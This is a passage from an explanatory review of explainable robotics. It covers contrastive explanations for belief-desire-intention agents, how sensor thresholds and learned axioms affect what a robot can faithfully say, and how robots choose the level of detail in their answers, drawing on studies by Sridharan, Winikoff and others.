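This approach requires the robot to store both the chosen plan and the rejected one, along with each plan's tasks and qualities and the rules for comparing them. The robot can only give reasons for choosing a whole plan, so it can explain why it brought tea but not why it went to the microwave first. These reasons are faithful if the robot uses the same rules to choose its plan. Programmers can add other qualities, such as the risk of injury or the robot's share of the work, but an explanation should cite them only if they affected the choice.

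### Citing goals and preferences

*Belief-desire-intention agents* make decisions differently. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe such an agent's desires as its long-term goals and its intentions as the goals it is actively pursuing. Its beliefs, like Baxter's, may be wrong. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) notes that most of these agents choose from plans that programmers wrote in advance, rather than computing their own. Each plan comes with conditions for using it, and the agent selects one that fits its goals and beliefs.

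This makes explanation easier, because the program already connects each action to a goal and to the conditions for choosing it. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the example of an agent that wants coffee:

```
Get coffee (choose one)
├── From the kitchen, if a staff card is available
│   ├── Get a card (choose one): its own or a colleague's
│   ├── Go to the kitchen
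│   └── Get the coffee
├── From Ann's office, if Ann is there
└── From the shop, if the agent has money
```

The agent fetched its own card, went to the kitchen and got the coffee. It also had money and could have borrowed a colleague's card, but Ann was out. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, an earlier method by Winikoff and others gives six reasons: the agent wanted kitchen coffee, its own card was available, a staff card was available, Ann was not in her office, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

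Winikoff shortens this long explanation by using the alternative in the question. If the person asks why the agent took its own card *instead of a colleague's*, they already accept that it was going to the kitchen. The new method leaves out goals that both actions serve, choices made higher up the tree, and the conditions for earlier actions. The remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. If the person doesn't name an alternative, the method combines the reasons for every action the agent could have taken instead, so the answer is longer.

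In a test on 1,000 randomly generated trees, contrastive explanations were shorter than full ones, and the difference grew as the full explanations got longer. Once full explanations had more than about ten reasons, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length.

Winikoff also analysed responses from 104 people who read online about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the figures were 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were statistically significant, but neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

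People preferred the shorter, contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others, with no significant preference in the rest. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that people hadn't expected the robot to toss the pancake, so the explanation addressed a question they didn't have. It seems safer to let the person name the alternative than to have the robot guess it.

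The preferences in these explanations may also be unfaithful to how the agent chose. The basic version of the method treats the option the agent took as preferred to any other available option, without looking up a recorded preference. That is correct for an agent that ranks its options, but not for one that takes the first option that fits. Applied to Baxter, the method would report that the robot preferred the table to the green block, when the solver just happened to return that plan. Winikoff notes that programmers can add information about values to the tree, which allows more precise reasons. If they don't, "I could have done either" would be a more accurate answer.

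The agent has to keep the tree, the sequence of actions, and a record of which conditions held when it made each choice. It has to record the conditions at the time because they may change before someone asks about them; Ann, for example, may be back in her office by then. Sado and colleagues describe an earlier system by Harbers and others that logs the agent's past beliefs, goals and actions, and selects from the log when someone wants an explanation.

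In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose sending all of a robot's information through one central unit, which contains a belief-desire-intention agent and a component that builds explanations. This component stores the raw sensor data, the beliefs the agent formed from them, and which plan the agent selected and why. The researchers have not built the system, but they describe how it would work on a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store.

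An inspector might ask the rover why it can't go to a certain point. The explaining component would give the agent an instruction to go there as a *dry run*, in which the agent reasons about it without moving the rover. The agent would find that the point is closer to a storage drum than the rules allow, and the rover would give that as its reason. Like Baxter's answer about the tennis ball, this explains an action that a rule forbids. But the inspector can ask before the rover acts, and can use the answers to test whether it will obey its safety rules. Most agents would need some modification to reason on request like this.

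An operator might also ask why the rover went to waypoint C instead of waypoint B. The rover could reply that its sensors had detected an obstacle on the way to B and that it must not collide with obstacles. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest it could show a picture of the obstacle as well. The operator can look up the rule about collisions in the program, but needs the sensor data to judge whether anything was really in the way.

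## Beliefs that come from sensors and learning

The obstacle in the rover's answer started as sensor readings, which software had to turn into a belief before the rover could cite it. Such beliefs are hard to explain in an integrated robot system because a belief may pass through several components before it reaches an answer, and each component represents the world differently.

### From camera image to "because"

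Baxter believes at the start that the blue block is on the orange one. If someone asks why, it replies that it observed the block there. Sridharan and Mota (2022), in *Combining Commonsense Reasoning and Knowledge Acquisition to Guide Deep Learning in Robotics*, describe what such an observation can involve when the camera measures depth as well as colour:

1. The camera produces a cloud of points in space for each object.
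2. The software draws a box around the orange block's points and divides the space around the box into six pyramids: above, below, left, right, front and behind. Most of the blue block's points fall in the upper pyramid, so the blue block is above the orange one.
3. The software measures the distances between points in the two clouds and takes the closest 10%. These are no more than a centimetre, so the blocks are touching.
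4. Both results enter the ASP program as literals. An axiom states that A is on B if A is above B and touching it, so the answer set says that the blue block is on the orange one.
5. When someone asks about this belief, the robot traces it back to the observation and inserts the literals into a sentence template.

The planner and the explanation software have only the literals, which don't record whether the blue block was well inside the upper pyramid or only just inside it.

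The robot starts with the pyramids, but as it processes more scenes, it also builds histograms of the angles and distances that go with each word, using labels from the pyramids and corrections from people. It then relies on whichever method has agreed with people more often. In a test on 200 pairs of objects, this combination labelled 87% of the relations correctly on average, compared with 70% for the pyramids alone. Both methods produce the same literals, so the robot can't say afterwards which one it used unless it keeps a separate record.

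Sridharan and Mota give an example of a geometric error. The software may conclude that a book under a large table is *in* the table, because the box around the table's points also encloses most of the book's points. If the robot then says that it observed the book in the table, it accurately reports the information its logic received. A person can tell that the answer is wrong, but can't tell from the answer that the box caused the error.

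### What a threshold throws away

The logical planner receives a detection as a plain fact if its probability is high enough. Sridharan, in *Integrating Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning in Robotics*, describes such facts as "statements known with complete certainty". One version of Baxter's software sets the threshold at 0.9, so the planner treats observations at 0.91 and 0.999 as equally certain and doesn't receive one at 0.89.

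The loss grows when an answer combines several observations. Baxter's reason for believing that the large cube was unstable had three parts: the can is below the cube, the can is small, and the cube is large. Suppose the vision software gave each of these a probability of 0.9 and the three are independent. The chance that all of them are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

There is therefore a 27% chance that at least one part of the reason is false, but the answer sounds as certain as if someone had measured both objects with a ruler.

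A plan can depend on many more observations than a single answer does. Seven objects make 21 pairs, and if the robot has a 0.9 probability of being right about one relation for each pair, the chance that it is right about all 21 is about 11%. This is a worst case, since many observations will have probabilities well above the 0.9 threshold and most plans don't depend on every pair.

The observations may not be independent either, since one error in the camera's estimate of the scene's scale could make both sizes wrong. Without assuming independence, we can only say that the probability that all three parts of the reason are true is between 70% and 90%. The cube may also be unstable for some other reason, so this range applies to the stated reason and not to the conclusion.

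Observations just below the threshold cause a different problem. Suppose the vision software gives an 85% probability that there is glue between the can and the cube. The logic doesn't receive this observation, so the default about towers applies and the robot says it has no reason to think the tower is stable. This is accurate for the logic, but it omits the vision software's evidence of glue.

Mota and Sridharan point out that non-monotonic reasoning lets the robot recover from a threshold that is too low, because a later observation can overturn a false belief. This protects the robot's future plans, but it doesn't help a person who asks for a reason before the robot makes that observation.

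Another remedy is to add probabilities to the logic. DeepProbLog, for example, combines neural networks with a logic language in which statements have probabilities. Sridharan and Mota object that some systems of this kind attach a probability to every statement, which isn't always meaningful. The objection seems right for a rule such as "don't pick up a block that is below another", which is an instruction and so can't have a 90% chance of being true. But it doesn't apply to observations, which already have a probability when they reach the threshold.

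An easier remedy would leave the planner unchanged and store each observation's probability beside its literal, for use only in answers. The robot could then add up the chances of error. If three observations each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 30%, even if the errors aren't independent, so the robot could say that it is at least 70% sure of its reason. It might be even more useful for the robot to name the observation it is least sure of, such as "I'm least sure that the can is small," which the person can check by looking.

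This works only if the probabilities are accurate. Mota and Sridharan put the error rate for recognising spatial relations at about 15%. If relations that pass the 0.9 threshold are wrong that often, the robot would still overstate its confidence.

In some of Sridharan's examples, the robot also highlights the parts of the camera image that are relevant to its answer. A person can then see whether the blue block was where the robot says it was, although the highlighting doesn't show how the vision software arrived at its label.

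### How the robot learns a missing rule

A robot cannot cite a rule that its program lacks, even if its vision is perfect. Sridharan and Mota describe a robot that has to put a red can on a white cube. The robot doesn't know that an irregular surface makes the object on top of it unstable. It moves a toy duck out of the way, puts the cube on the duck, and then observes that the cube is not on the duck, from which it learns the missing rule. When it gets the same task again, it puts the cube on the table.

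In Mota and Sridharan's system, the robot looks for a missing executability condition when an action fails to produce an expected result, and for a missing causal law when the action produces an unexpected one. It simulates the action from different starting states and records the facts that involve the same objects, replacing their names with variables. It also records whether the mismatch with its expectations occurred or, for a causal law, what the unexpected result was. It learns state constraints, such as rules about stability, from scenes it already has the correct labels for.

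The robot then builds a *decision tree*, which sorts the examples by one question at a time. At each point it chooses the question that most reduces *entropy*, a measure of how mixed the labels are. If a share *p* of the examples has one label and the rest have the other, the entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

It is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the labels are the same.

Suppose the robot has 20 labelled objects, of which 10 are unstable, so the entropy is 1. It first tries asking whether each object stands on something irregular. Eight objects do, and all are unstable, so their entropy is 0. Of the other 12, two are unstable, so their entropy is 0.65. The average, weighted by the number of objects, is 0.39, a reduction of 0.61. If no other question reduces entropy by more, the robot uses this one.

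Each branch of the finished tree is a possible axiom. Sridharan and Mota's robot considers a branch only if at least 95% of the examples at its end have the same label and it covers at least 5% of the training examples. The branch for irregular surfaces passes, since it covers 40% of the examples and all of them are unstable:

```
¬stable(A)  ←  above(A, B), has_surface(B, irregular)
```

In the other branch, 10 of the 12 objects (83%) are stable, which is too low a share for an ordinary axiom. But the robot lowers the requirement to 70% when it looks for defaults, so it might learn that objects are normally stable unless they stand on something irregular.

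A tree built from so few examples can easily pick up coincidences. To filter them out, the robot builds the tree from a random half of the examples and checks the candidate axioms against the other half. It does this 100 times and keeps only the axioms that turn up in at least 40% of the rounds. If several versions of an axiom remain, it tries them in different combinations on ten labelled scenes and keeps the most accurate combination.

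The robot can also forget axioms it has learned. Each one has a strength of *e*^(−α*n*) after *n* steps, where α starts at 1, and the robot deletes it when its strength falls below 0.1. An axiom learned once and never used is deleted by the third step. Using an axiom or learning it again restores its strength to 1 and slows its decay. If this happens after one step, α falls to 0.5, and the axiom then lasts until the fifth step without further use.

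This procedure worked very well for ordinary axioms in simulated scenes. The researchers removed three state constraints about stability and three about occlusion (whether one object hides another), and the robot learned from sets of 50 labelled images. Of the axioms it learned, 98% were correct (precision), and it found 100% of the missing axioms (recall). For defaults, precision was only 78% and recall 62%, because exceptions to a default are hard to distinguish from evidence against it.

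Some of the mistakes would make strange explanations. When the search included defaults, the robot learned that an object is stable if it is behind another one, probably because objects that stand directly on the floor are usually stable and often have something in front of them. If the robot used this rule and someone asked why it thought a mug was stable, "Because it is behind the box" would be a faithful answer. It would also alert a programmer to the bad rule, which is a good reason to learn rules in a form that people can read.

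A robot that forgets rarely used axioms can lose a correct one, and it cannot then give that axiom as the reason for a decision it made a week earlier. The robot needs the axiom only when the situation comes up again, but a person may ask about the old decision at any time. A programmer could solve this by archiving deleted axioms with the dates they were in force.

### A question the robot could not answer

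A missing rule can also interrupt a conversation. In one of Mota and Sridharan's simulated scenes, the robot has put a white block on a green can. When someone asks why the robot didn't pick up the can at a later step, it answers that the white block was on the can. The person then asks why the robot believed that.

The robot can explain how the block got onto the can only if it has the causal law for putting things down. Without that law, its camera may show the block on the can, but no rule connects the block's position to the robot's own action. After learning the law, the robot replies that it put the block there.

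The first answer in this exchange did not need the law, so a robot can give good reasons for its actions and still be unable to explain the beliefs those reasons depend on. Someone testing a robot's explanations should therefore always ask at least one follow-up question.

### Answers with and without the learned rules

Mota and Sridharan measured how much learning helps. They removed five axioms from the robot's program: three executability conditions and two causal laws. One of the missing conditions prevented the robot from picking up an object while holding another. They then ran the learning procedure 20 times:

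| Scoring | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: any difference from the original axiom is an error | 69.2% | 78.3% |
| Relaxed: unnecessary extra conditions are allowed | 96% | 95.1% |

Most of the errors under strict scoring were therefore axioms with an unnecessary condition. According to one, when the robot puts an object down, the object is no longer in its hand, provided that some other object isn't in its hand. Relaxed scoring is reasonable for planning, because such a condition often makes no difference. Strict scoring matters more for explanations, because a robot that gives an axiom's conditions as its reasons will also mention the unnecessary one.

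The researchers next compared the robot's plans with and without the learned axioms. They set five goals for each of 20 arrangements of real objects and 20 simulated ones, which made 100 planning problems of each kind. With the learned axioms, the average share of plans that failed to reach the goal fell from 55% to zero in real scenes and from 43% to zero in simulated ones. The share of plans that were the best possible rose from 33% to 89% in real scenes but only from 13% to 24% in simulated ones, which had more objects, many of them small. Many of the remaining plans required assuming an exception to a default, such as the one against stacking things on a small base.

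For each problem the robot also answered four questions, including the "why" and "why not" questions already discussed. That made 400 answers for real scenes and 400 for simulated ones. Here precision is the share of the robot's literals that belonged in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the expected literals that the robot included. Each cell gives the result without the learned axioms, then with them:

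| Question | Real: precision (%) | Real: recall (%) | Simulated: precision (%) | Simulated: recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the plan? | 74.9 → 100 | 63.3 → 100 | 71.9 → 100 | 59.4 → 100 |
| Why this action? | 72.2 → 94.0 | 65.0 → 94.0 | 66.5 → 95.0 | 58.5 → 95.0 |
| Why not that action? | 100 → 95.9 | 68.9 → 100 | 86.8 → 95.2 | 63.0 → 100 |
| Why this belief? | 95.7 → 100 | 95.7 → 100 | 94.6 → 100 | 91.2 → 100 |

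Answers about beliefs were already good without the learned axioms, because few of them depended on those axioms. Adding the axioms lowered only one score, the precision of "why not" answers in real scenes. A robot with more axioms can find more reasons against an action, and it sometimes gave one that was not in the reference answer.

In 2021 the group repeated the experiment with 40 arrangements of each kind, giving 200 plans and 800 questions. Sridharan reports similar results from an experiment of this size. Incorrect plans fell from 49% to zero in real scenes and from 40% to zero in simulated ones. In real scenes, the precision of answers to "why this action?" rose from 76.3% to 95.3%. The precision of "why not" answers stayed at 96.6%, so the small drop in these answers in the first experiment may have been chance. The figures for learning the five axioms match the earlier ones after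 rounding, so they probably come from the original 20 runs.

### What matching literals can measure

These scores show that the software reliably retrieves the facts its designers think an answer should contain, which matters because an answer without the relevant facts is unlikely to be much use. But the comparison favours the learned axioms by design, because the robot without them was the same robot with five rules deleted.

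The robot describes its plan by reading the actions from the answer set, which should work equally well for a good plan or a bad one. Yet recall for these descriptions was only 63% without the learned axioms, probably because the robot accurately described a plan that differed from the expected one. If so, a faithful description of a bad plan gets a low score as an explanation.

The scores are also weak evidence that the stated facts were true, because an answer can get every literal right and still misdescribe the scene. Answers about beliefs in real scenes scored 100%, even though the robot misjudged about 15% of spatial relations. Both figures can be right if the score checks whether the robot retrieved the observation it had used, not whether that observation was correct. The researchers also report an error rate of 5–10% for learning constraints.

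A reference answer can also leave out a correct explanation. The large box on the toy duck was unstable for two reasons, and a robot that gave one would lose marks if the reference contained only the other. No one outside the project judged the answers, and in the later experiment the designer wrote the reference answers by hand.

A fairer test would separately score whether the answer matches the robot's reasoning, whether the facts in it are true, and whether the listener can use it. The researchers could probably have measured the first two with the data they had.

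### Do the learned rules explain the neural network?

When Sridharan and Mota's robot can't determine by logic whether a tower is stable, it passes part of the image to a neural network. To choose that part, it finds the axioms that have stability in their heads, identifies "above" in their conditions, and selects the objects that stand on one another. The robot can therefore give a readable reason for sending the network the stack and not the mug beside it, but not for the network's judgment about stability.

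The robot builds its decision trees from the same parts of the images that it used to train the network. Sridharan and Mota therefore suggest that learning the axioms also indirectly helps people understand the network.

The suggestion is weaker than it sounds, because the trees learn from the correct labels and not from the network's outputs, so they describe when towers are stable. The trees would be exactly the same if the network had learned to call towers unstable whenever the background was dark. They also use facts such as "the lower object is irregular", while the network uses pixels.

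The problem is clearest when the network is wrong. Suppose the network is right about 80% of towers and the learned axioms are right about all of them. The axioms then agree with the network 80% of the time, but they disagree with it every time it is wrong, which is when someone most needs an explanation. Accuracy of around 80% is realistic here. One of the networks needed about 600 training images to reach 77% with the help of logical reasoning, and about 1,000 without it.

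When Sridharan and Mota trained a network on 100 images without the help of reasoning, its accuracy fell from about 65% to 62% as they increased the variety of backgrounds. The background, which no axiom mentions, was therefore affecting its output. The networks that worked with the logic were much less sensitive to the background, but this doesn't show that they had learned the same rules as the trees.

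One could explain the network by training a decision tree on the network's own labels. Mota and Sridharan cite work by Ribeiro and colleagues that explains a model by fitting a simpler one to its predictions. The researchers would then have to check how often the tree gives the same answers as the network on new images, especially when the network is wrong. Sridharan and Mota leave the use of learned axioms to study networks for future work.

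Until someone does this, a robot that gives a learned axiom as the reason for a network's classification is justifying the classification, not faithfully explaining it. The robot would be more accurate if it said, "An image classifier labelled the tower unstable. I also have a rule that towers on irregular surfaces are unstable, and this one is on a duck." The listener would then know that there are two sources and that they agree.

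The learned axioms help explanation in another way, by replacing some of the network's work. Once the robot has the rule about irregular surfaces, it can judge the tower on the duck by logic alone and cite the rule it actually used.

### Teammates and guesses about the future

Recent work by the group adds beliefs about future events. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025), in *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, put up to three software agents in a simulated home with a simulated human. They had to make breakfast, set up a workstation and do other chores without having worked together before and without talking to one another.

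Each agent predicts what its teammates will do next, using small decision trees learned from 1,000 records of earlier behaviour. Each tree answers a single question, such as whether the human will pick up a book now, based on factors like the person's last two actions, their position and what they are holding. The tree can reach an answer after any test, so the reason for a prediction is usually short and readable.

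These predictions become part of the agent's plan. In one example, the human picked up a cupcake while the agent fetched a board game, and the team finished its tasks in 28 steps. Without predictions, both went for the cupcake, and the tasks took 34 steps. If someone asked the agent why it left the cupcake, the faithful answer would be that it expected the human to take it. Sometimes the human never takes the predicted action, so the agent has to make clear that it predicted the action and did not observe it. Otherwise, the human will hear a claim about something they never did.

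The agent also uses a large language model to guess the next task so it can prepare. A simple checking program compares the guesses with past routines, then removes or reorders them. On its own, the model included packing a bag in its list for a weekday at home. The checker would have removed this task because the human wasn't going out. The agent can explain the removal by citing the past routines, but it has no comparable record of why the model suggested packing a bag.

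Leaving these components out to make the agent easier to explain would make the team less efficient. On average, the team needed 1.1 times as many steps without predictions of the human's actions, 1.3 times as many without the guesses about future tasks, and 1.4 times as many without either. Dodampegama and Sridharan tested four hypotheses about performance, but none about explanations.

In *Collaborate and explain on-the-fly* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2026), the agent also learns from what the human tells it. The human might say that an agent can't put the cake in the microwave because the door is closed. A language model helps turn the sentence into a new axiom. If the human later asks why the agent believes this axiom, the best answer may be "Because you told me". The agent should keep the original sentence, since the language model could have translated it incorrectly.

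This version also explains the decisions and beliefs of other agents, which is a much bolder claim than explaining its own. A tree might correctly predict that a woman will pick up a book because it is a weekday and she has just walked to the shelf. Those facts explain the agent's prediction, but they may have nothing to do with why she wanted the book. A real person's reasons would be hard to find out. In the 2025 experiments, however, the simulated human was an ASP program with its own rules and preferences, so a researcher could compare the agent's explanation with the rules that produced the simulated human's action.

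## How much to say and at what level of detail

A robot that has delivered a book could describe the job in one sentence or in forty steps, and both descriptions could be faithful. Sridharan and Meadows (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, want the robot to choose the amount and kind of detail for each answer. Their theory has five principles:

- An explanation should contain information relevant to the question, at a suitable level of abstraction.
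- The robot should be able to describe its decisions, its beliefs and the experiences behind them while it works.
- As little of the software as possible should be specific to one task or domain.
- The robot should take account of what people understand and how they respond.
- The robot should explain itself with knowledge that it can revise when observations contradict it.

Sridharan and Meadows show why relevance matters by imagining a robot that lacks the first principle and reports, "I moved somewhere. Then I used something to act on something."

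### Three ways to vary an answer

The theory places every explanation on three axes. *Abstraction* is the level at which the robot describes the world, such as rooms and whole objects or grid cells and the handles of cups. *Specificity* is which considerations the robot mentions. *Verbosity* is how fully it tells them. Here is one delivery at both ends of each axis, adapted from Sridharan and Meadows's examples:

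| Axis | Less detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | I picked up the robotics book in the study and took it to the engineer in the office. | I went to cell 4 of the study, picked up the robotics book by its spine, left through cell 2 and gave the book to the engineer in cell 7 of the office. |
| Specificity | I took the long corridor because the short one was crowded. | I took the long corridor because the short one was crowded, I had enough charge for the detour, and I wanted to finish the delivery safely. |
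| Verbosity | I gave the engineer the book, which achieved the goal. | I picked up the book, so it was in my hand. I moved to the office, so the book was there too. I could then give it to the engineer because we were in the same place. |

In the software, a request for more or less detail changes specificity and verbosity together.

Sridharan and Meadows also show how much a robot can shorten its description of a plan. After a simulated robot bakes biscuits, a person asks it to describe the plan. The robot gives the colour and size of every bowl and reports each time it opened or closed the oven. When the person asks for something more concise, it drops the adjectives and uses labels such as `bowl5`. When the person asks again, it says in only six sentences that it preheated the oven, mixed five ingredients, scraped the mixture onto a tray, baked it for 20 minutes, put the tray on the table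 and achieved its goal.

The middle version is shorter than the first but may be harder to use. Someone standing in the kitchen can find the small yellow bowl, but probably doesn't know which bowl the program calls `bowl5`.

### Rooms, cells and the link between them

The robot can change its level of abstraction because it plans with rooms and whole objects but acts on a finer description. The fine description divides each object into parts as well as each room into cells, and has its own versions of the actions, such as moving to a cell instead of a room. Axioms connect it to the coarse one. Marking fine-level properties with an asterisk, one of them is:

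```
loc(O, P)  if  component(C, P), loc*(O, C)
```

An object is in a place if it is in a cell that belongs to that place. The robot may be unable to observe directly that it is in the study, but it can test whether it is in a particular cell and infer its place from the result.

Suppose the coarse plan calls for the robot to move from the office to the kitchen. Planning that move with every cell and object in the building would take too long, so the robot *zooms*. It keeps only itself, the two rooms and their cells, and drops axioms irrelevant to the move, such as those about picking things up. It then finds a sequence of moves between cells and carries them out. It adds the outcomes to its fine-level record and the conclusions it draws from them to its coarse-level record.

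*REBA* calls the fine description a *refinement* of the coarse one and proves that for every coarse step there is a path of fine steps between matching states. When the robot says it moved to the study, it has recorded reaching cell 4, which is part of the study. The short answer therefore follows from the detailed record, whereas a separately written summary could fail to match it.

The proof is about the robot's model, so a sensing error could still make both answers wrong. It also covers only abstraction, so it doesn't ensure that a robot keeps the important details when it mentions fewer considerations or skips some of its actions.

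Some reasons exist at only one level of detail. When someone asks the robot why it moved to cell 4 of the study, it replies that it had to fetch the book from the table, which is in that cell. The coarse description has no cells, so the robot can't answer the question from its coarse plan, however much it says.

### Narrating a route

An earlier system also used three axes. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, wanted CoBot, a mobile robot that carries objects and accompanies visitors around university buildings, to describe its journeys in words. They called this *verbalization*, by analogy with visualization. Two of their axes have the same names as Sridharan and Meadows's but work differently:

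| Axis | Rosenthal and colleagues | Sridharan and Meadows |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Vocabulary, in four levels from map coordinates to landmarks | The description of the world that the robot reasons with |
| Specificity | How finely to divide the route: one overview, a phrase per floor, or every stretch | Which considerations to mention |
| Third axis | Locality: the whole route, one region, or the area around a landmark | Verbosity: how fully to tell them |

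CoBot's software chooses a vocabulary and uses it to label the route. It then selects the part of the route the person cares about, divides that part into segments and fills in a sentence template for each. In one example, CoBot travels from an office on the third floor to one on the seventh. In the detailed version with landmarks, it mentions two corridors, the lift, a bridge and a kitchen. In a brief version for the seventh floor, it reports only that it travelled 56.18 metres in 75 seconds.

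Rosenthal and colleagues tried all 36 combinations of levels on 24 routes. Detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and overviews averaged 10 to 18. Summaries, with one phrase per floor, were hardly longer than overviews because half of the routes stayed on one floor. The settings therefore changed the text, but the researchers didn't ask whether anyone found one version more useful than another.

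CoBot's narratives also describe what the robot did without explaining why. *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language* (Selvaraj, 2017) makes this distinction. A robot that says it came by Fifth Avenue has described its route, and it explains the route only if it adds that this was the shortest way. The intended users in the 2016 paper include an office worker who wants to know why the robot was late. None of the 36 settings would provide that reason, because they all concern where CoBot went, how far and for how long.

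Sridharan and Meadows object that CoBot's method is hard-coded for moving around a building. That is true of the original program but less true of the idea, since Zhu, Perera and colleagues, in *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*, built a verbalization system for a humanoid's work in a kitchen. The more important difference between CoBot and the delivery robot is that CoBot's levels change only the wording and which details are included, while the delivery robot plans at both of its levels of abstraction and can look for reasons at either.

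### 10,000 simulated trials

Sridharan and Meadows tested how quickly and reliably their robot could build explanations at different levels of detail. They ran 10,000 simulated deliveries, varying the starting state, the goal and the questions. Each room had either 4 cells or 100. They compared three settings, from "low" (coarse description, few considerations, little said about each) to "high" (the opposite on all three axes). The average computing times, not counting planning, were:

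| Cells per room | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00014 | 0.00025 | 0.0027 |
| 100 | 0.00041 | 0.0154 | 0.232 |

The paper gives no unit, but the figures are presumably in seconds. With 25 times as many cells, the least detailed explanations took about three times as long to compute and the most detailed about 86 times as long. All three axes changed together, so the results don't show which one caused the difference.

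Even the slowest average would be about a quarter of a second, which a person would hardly notice. Listening to a plan takes far longer. Plans in the larger rooms had around 40 steps, so at ten words per step and 160 words per minute, the robot would need two and a half minutes to describe one.

The robot produced a "reasonable" explanation in every trial. The researchers counted an answer as reasonable if it included most of the objects and attributes in a reference explanation, which they computed from complete knowledge of the domain. An answer could therefore pass even if it left out the one object that mattered or reversed the relation between two objects. It could also contain any amount of irrelevant detail, so the test is a poor guide to how much a robot should say.

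### When the question is unclear

The robot may not know which event a person is asking about, for example when it has put the same block down twice. In *Answer me this* (Mota and Sridharan, 2021), the robot then asks a clarifying question.

In one simulated scene, the robot has moved a red cube and a yellow cube to the table at different steps. Someone asks why it put "the cube" on the table. The cubes have similar sizes and the same shape, so the robot asks, "What is the color of the cube?" When the person says yellow, the robot can answer that it moved the yellow cube because it had to put the yellow cylinder on the green cube underneath it.

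To choose what to ask about, the robot applies three tests in order:

1. It prefers attributes that leave the fewest objects as possible matches.
2. Among the remaining questions, it prefers those that mention the fewest attributes, since a long question is more likely to confuse people.
3. If there is still a tie, it prefers the attribute with the highest rank.

The rank is a weighted sum:

rank = α × (human preference) + β × (detection complexity).

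Human preference reflects how readily people use an attribute to describe an object. In the paper's example, the weight on preference (α) is 0.6 and the weight on detection complexity (β) is 0.4. Colour scores 0.5 for preference and 0.9 for detection complexity, so its rank is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. Size gets 0.50 and shape 0.36. The name "detection complexity" is confusing because a higher value raises the rank, which makes sense only if the value measures how easily the robot detects the attribute.

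The robot can also use its axioms to narrow the choice. Suppose someone tells it to put a mug on "the yellow object" in a scene with a yellow duck, a yellow cylinder and a yellow block. Belief tracing finds rules against using the duck, which has an irregular surface, and the cylinder, which has something on top of it, so the robot asks whether the person means the block.

This guess can be wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a person asks the robot to move the yellow object onto the green cube. Of the yellow objects, the block is already there and the cylinder is under other things, so the robot suggests the duck. But the person wanted the cylinder, which the robot had to uncover first. People often ask for things that are not yet possible, so the rules are better for ranking the candidates than for eliminating them. For a question about the past, the robot's record of its actions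 should be a safer guide, since the robot cannot have picked up an object it never touched.

Mota and Sridharan tested the method on 200 simulated scenes of 7 to 15 objects, 2 to 10 of which the person might have meant. The robot typically needed one clarifying question, compared with at least two for a baseline that chose attributes at random. Its answers after the first question were also more accurate than the baseline's, and the axioms improved them further. The random baseline is easy to beat, though, because it may ask about size when all the yellow objects are the same size. The paper reports no trials with people, who might not know what the robot means by "shape" or might give an answer it didn't expect.

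Jackson and Williams warn in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* that a robot can also send an unintended message by asking for clarification as soon as it detects ambiguity. If someone told Baxter to throw the block at a colleague, "Which block?" would suggest that Baxter was willing to do it. Their robot checks whether each possible meaning is acceptable before it responds. This mostly matters for commands, since a question about a past action doesn't ask the robot to do anything.

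### Choosing a level for a particular person

The three axes describe how an answer can vary, but they don't determine whether a visitor should hear about rooms or cells. Rosenthal and colleagues left personalization to future work. Sridharan and Meadows start from a baseline or from the level used in the previous exchange.

One method places each explanation on axes such as verbosity, then revises the chosen point in response to feedback. Certain phrases trigger a change. "Very briefly tell me", for example, lowers verbosity. *Dynamic generation and refinement of robot verbalization* studies how people ask for different narratives and trains a language model to turn these requests into settings for the robot CoBot. *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback* (2020) describes a system that keeps a person's preferred level of detail and lets them update it after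 each explanation. *Towards Probabilistic Planning of Explanations for Robot Navigation* (2024) proposes that the robot treat such preferences as probabilities and use them to plan what to say.

Feedback is a good way to fix an answer that is obviously too long, but it works less well when something is missing. If the robot says it avoided a crowded corridor but doesn't mention its battery, the listener has no reason to ask about the battery.

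A request for "more detail" is ambiguous because it could refer to any of the three axes. When a person asked the delivery robot for a more detailed description, it added cell numbers and mentioned that one book had a hard cover, but the person might have wanted to know why it had moved that book. A robot that can ask which cube someone means could also ask whether they want more detail about the route or the reasons.

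Kumar and Edan (2025), in *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI*, tested a robot that said very little at first and added detail on request. When their cube-sorting robot arm needed help, it announced only "Error occurred", and people could then ask what was wrong and why. Five of 10 people fixed the problem with a version of the dialogue that gave a short answer to "why", and 8 of 10 did with a version that gave a fuller one. That is too few people to establish that the fuller answer was better. But some people failed with each version even though they could ask questions, so answering on request isn't always enough.

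A larger experiment shows that adding detail can also make things worse. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), 55 people who had never worked physically with a robot helped a Baxter robot fill a shelf. When Baxter failed, it explained the failure at one of three levels of detail. At the low level, it named the failed action and made a short request, such as "Carry it for me". At the medium level, it added the cause. At the high level, it also mentioned the last successful action and made a more exact request.

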